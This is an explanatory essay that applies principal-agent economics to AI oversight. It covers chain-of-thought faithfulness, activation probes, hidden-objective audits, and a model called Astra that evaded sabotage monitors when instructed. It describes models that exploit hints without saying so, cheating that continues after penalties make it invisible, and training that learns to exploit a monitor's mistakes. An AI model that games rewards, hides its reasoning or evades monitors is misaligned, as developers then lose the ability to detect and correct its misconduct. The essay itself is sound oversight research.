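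The share of these cases in which the model made an acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The results also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

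Hints are an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. Reasoning models were unfaithful less often than other models, but they still were sometimes.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative in Holmstrom's sense. Suppose a hint influences 30 percent of answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 40 percent of those cases and never otherwise. A developer who sees a mention can then be certain that the hint influenced the answer, but without a mention, the probability that it did falls only from 30 to about 20 percent.

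Training that grades only outcomes does not reward faithful reasoning, because an answer earns the same score whether or not the reasoning mentions a hint the model used. Young cites a 2025 study in which models learned through reinforcement to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. In the study's main test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

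### Internal activations

Activations reflect everything the network computes, but they are lists of numbers rather than text. Researchers often read them with a *probe*, a small model that learns to use the activations to predict some property, such as whether a claim is false.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpreting neural networks, built probes for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label each claim as supported or not. A probe learned to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. Given one false claim and one supported claim, it rated the false one as more suspect about 94 percent of the time. In a more realistic test on a later version of the model, the probe flagged 61 percent of all false claims, and 88 percent of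 the claims it flagged were false.

Prasad and colleagues used other probes to evaluate Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims. Choosing among 256 attempts with these probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing with Gemma's own verbal ratings. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from those ratings.

Scoring attempts with probes also costs far less, about $3,800 over 300 training steps compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. But a probe needs labeled examples, so someone must already be able to recognize what it should detect.

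A probe can also learn something other than what its designers intended. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that certain probes detected whether a model was working under deceptive instructions, not whether it had deceived anyone. Probes trained only on neutrally worded examples relied on shortcuts that failed after trivial changes. Adding examples in four styles helped them generalize.

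In an audit for hidden objectives, the investigator does not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for practicing such audits, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator questions a model and tries to identify the behavior, sometimes with tools for reading the model's internals. Comparing its success with different tools shows how much each one adds, which is close to the informativeness principle's test for a useful signal. The right answer is known in these audits, but a developer who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't be sure that there was nothing to find.

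### When the record becomes part of the reward

In Holmstrom's model, basing pay on a signal doesn't change how the signal depends on the action. Basing an AI model's reward on its reasoning can break the link between its reasoning and its actions, because training then favors whatever reasoning scores well. In 2025, Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI reported that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating made such reasoning rarer but did not end the cheating.

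Selection alone can produce this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among 100 outputs that pass the tests, 60 are honest, 36 cheat and mention it in their reasoning, and 4 cheat without mentioning it. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches the 36, which is 90 percent of the cheating. If training removes every output the monitor catches and leaves the others in the same proportions, cheating falls from 40 percent of outputs to about 6 percent, but the monitor catches none of the cheating that remains.

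The penalty helped in this example. On a harder problem, there might be 1 honest output for every 36 that cheat openly and 4 that cheat without mentioning it. After the same training, 80 percent of the passing outputs would cheat. The monitor would detect no cheating in either case, so the developer could no longer tell a large improvement from a small one.

Prasad and colleagues report a more encouraging result from training on activations. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. For retractions and corrections, the reward combined a second probe's score with ratings for readability and relevance. The second probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so training could change the text but not the network the probe read.

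The full system reduced false claims by 58 percent. Most of this reduction came from monitoring and correcting answers as the model wrote them. The inserted corrections made the rest of each answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points, and the repaired claims themselves accounted for 13. The model's own tendency to make fewer false claims accounted for the other 10. Even without the new training, the original model made roughly 31 percent fewer false claims when it had the monitor and inserted corrections.

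The trained model's ordinary answers still contained about 63 claims on average, so it did not simply avoid making claims. The probes also worked about as well on its activations as on the original model's. But Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any systematic errors it made could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand. They acknowledge that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

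Developers can also keep records out of the reward and use them only for monitoring. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its written reasoning. But OpenAI also reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can detect misconduct, is lower than Sol's.

When OpenAI tested the models without telling them to evade monitoring, a monitor that saw only the reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra. In some tests, this was because Astra's final answers acknowledged more of what had influenced them. In another, it was because Astra hid a violation less skillfully than Sol.

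Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models instructions for how to write their reasoning, for example using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. Astra's control increased during reinforcement training, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

When instructed to secretly carry out sabotage, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, although a sensitive monitor that saw the entire record missed very little. OpenAI stresses that its concerns come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally respected security restrictions better than Sol did. But it also says that if monitorability keeps falling like this, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misconduct.

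### Hidden, unread and unrewarded

Astra can solve harder problems without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI can still record the activations, so this work isn't hidden in the economist's sense. But people mostly can't read activations, which have replaced written reasoning as the record of this work.

A similar problem exists in ordinary companies. Holmström describes how managers at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not requested. The accounts were in the bank's own books, and the bank measured its branch managers' performance every day, but it counted the empty accounts as sales. A complete record of the managers' results did not prevent the fraud, because the bank misinterpreted them.

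In economic theory, a principal who can see the agent's action should pay directly for the right one. The principal must be able to recognize the right action, so a record that nobody understands is not enough. Wang and Huang's distortion index has a similar limit, since a developer may be able to read what a reward model rewards but not what it should reward.

The prediction of neglect depends on what the reward responds to, whether or not anyone can see the action. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, anyone could see that "config" did not explain the code, but the reward did not depend on an explanation. Developers can fix this kind of neglect by building what they already understand into the reward.

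An AI monitor that reads the records may make the same mistake every time, as a reward model can. If training rewards what the monitor approves, the system being trained can learn to exploit those mistakes. The economic model of manipulable measures then describes the problem better than the informativeness principle does, even though the developer has recorded every action.
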